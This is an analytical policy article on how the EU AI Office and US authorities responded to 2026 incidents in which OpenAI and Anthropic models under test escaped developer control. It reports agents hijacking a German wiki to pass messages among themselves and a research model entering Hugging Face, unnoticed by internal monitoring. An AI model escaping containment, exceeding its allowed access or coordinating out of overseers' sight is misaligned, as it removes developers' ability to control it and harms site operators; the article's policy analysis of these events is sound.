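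In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not sent a formal report on this incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Four days of disruption at a widely used site might count as serious harm to property, but OpenAI could reply that a pause in new registrations is an inconvenience. The Code's five-day deadline doesn't settle the argument, because it applies only if a cybersecurity breach counts as serious.

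In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. It also filed a report, but the Commission refused to say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident for weeks before saying anything in public, so the company could have missed the 15-day deadline for serious harm, if that deadline applied.

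Probably no deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor its category for serious harm, because nothing was stolen from the wiki and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Each deadline depends on the type of damage, so there may be none for a model that escapes its developer's control and does something pointless, even if the escape is a serious warning about what the model could do next.

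The reporting deadlines also start only when a firm becomes aware of an incident, so poor monitoring can delay a report without breaking the five-day rule. Outside researchers discovered the wiki incident, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. The Code's separate commitments on monitoring and security would have to address this weakness in the reporting rules.

The Commission seems to read the incident reports it receives critically. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the reports "are not just a tick-box" and that firms must be precise about the measures they intend to take. Neither voluntary pledge made anyone responsible for telling OpenAI to be that precise.

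### From questions to possible proceedings

The incidents led the AI Office to ask for more than general descriptions of safeguards. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the Office had asked in its first requests, among other things, whether firms run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

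Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. By Constantin's account of the report, both firms had volunteered documents, and the AI Office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient. This would clearly show what the new powers add, because a regulator under a voluntary pledge would have had only what the firms chose to hand over. But the claim comes from a single news report, and Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech that day.

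In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic, telling journalists that the AI Office had sent them specific questions on Friday, 6 November. It had asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, dates the Commission's approach to October, so the two accounts may describe different letters. The commissioner's own statement is the better evidence for the detailed questions.

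She also said that the firms had reported incidents, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies themselves, she said, sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This account, from the official in charge of the system, supports both sides of the argument about the Code, because reports are reaching a regulator that previously had no right to them but are too incomplete for it to know how often models escape.

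The Commission received the firms' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission had also asked the firms how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. Their answers might be the first direct evidence of a change in practice, but the answers are confidential.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement.

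### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

The planned case depends on whether the AI Office has authority over model testing, which is legally unsettled. The models that broke out were under test, and OpenAI has said the one mainly responsible for entering Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never released. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts testing outside the office's authority.

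Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but a model that isn't on the market can't be withdrawn from it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, also argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development.

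The Commission rejects this view, though its representatives have given different answers:

- Its statement to Soares was the broadest. Duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.
- Regnier told AFP that the law can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express).
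- An unnamed official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico).

Suppose two developers test dangerous models in equally insecure environments. By luck, the first developer's model stays inside, while the second's escapes and breaks into a Belgian hospital's systems. On the first answer, both developers have failed to manage the risk, and the AI Office could act against either. On the official's answer, it could act only against the second developer, and only after the break-in. If the second model had instead broken into the systems of an Australian company with no European customers, the AI Office might not be able to act against either developer. This helps explain why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had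 affected organizations in the EU.

The Act gives good support to the broad reading, that providers' duties begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from selling them, a duty KultureGeek notes in its account of the dispute. If the duty began only at release, the word "development" would add very little. The Commission could argue that a firm with systemic-risk models already on the market must also manage the risks of its next model. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

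The exemption, however, explicitly names testing. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the legislators were thinking of planned trials, and an accidental escape does not fit that exclusion well. A court might reasonably decide that a general duty in Article 55 cannot override a specific exemption for testing.

The Code is clearer than the Act about managing risks before a model's release. Its commitments on risk assessment, security and incident reporting apply "along the entire model lifecycle", and under Measure 1.2 signatories also run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised to manage these risks before release, whatever the Act requires. But if the exemption covers the tests, the Commission cannot fine them for breaking those promises, and the promises have little more legal force than the Seoul commitments.

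Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. He is a member of the scientific panel, so he is not a detached observer, but that is unlikely to make him understate the Act's reach. If he is right, the Commission could win against OpenAI over this incident and a similar escape next year might still fall outside the rules.

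Even if the Act applies, a suitable remedy is hard to find. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had fixed the problem, or that it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested checking whether firms had kept their commitments under the Code and clarifying which safeguards the regulator could require, such as cutting off internet access until a firm had solved its safety problems. These steps would be more useful than recalling a model that was never on sale.

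### What American authorities did without a code

American authorities have also opened investigations, without needing anything like the Code. On 30 September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several US states were also investigating.

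The FTC, like the AI Office, can demand documents from a company under its general powers, but only the AI Office can check the answers against the Code. If a signatory admits that it gave no outside evaluator access after release, the AI Office can point to the measure that requires access and ask what the firm did instead. The FTC has no such rule, so it would have to show that the firm deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Poor containment during an internal test may be neither deceptive nor unfair to consumers.

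US lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face incident with a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). If Congress passed it, the department would have more direct power over models in testing than the AI Office clearly has today.

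In June, before these incidents became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. This was its most forceful action against a developer that year, and no AI Office measure so far has been nearly as forceful. A government evidently does not need a detailed code to restrict a model quickly. But the order rested on national security and did not set a standard of care that other developers could follow. It also delayed Europe's own safety tests.

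### Pressure to act, and pressure to hold back

SaferAI and other organizations had urged the Commission in a letter before August to use its powers early, arguing that the whole system's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and that the group wanted its view on record before the first decisions. She also cautioned against neglecting risks, such as biological ones, that had not yet produced a visible warning.

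The Commission could also weaken its position against every developer if it rushed into a weak case and lost on the testing exemption. It would be worth taking a few months to establish which models escaped, what they did and whether they affected anyone in the EU. The same patience is hard to defend on reporting, because the duty to report has applied since August 2025 and the regulator was still learning of some incidents from newspapers more than a year later.

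President Trump opposes regulation of the AI sector and has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg noted that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also wants to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. She needs both firms' cooperation, even though the Commission would be investigating them, and the effort would be harder without American support.

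There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed a case. When Bloomberg reported the possible delay to January, the Commission had received the firms' replies no more than a few weeks earlier. Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in January would only just meet the timetable the campaigners had in mind.
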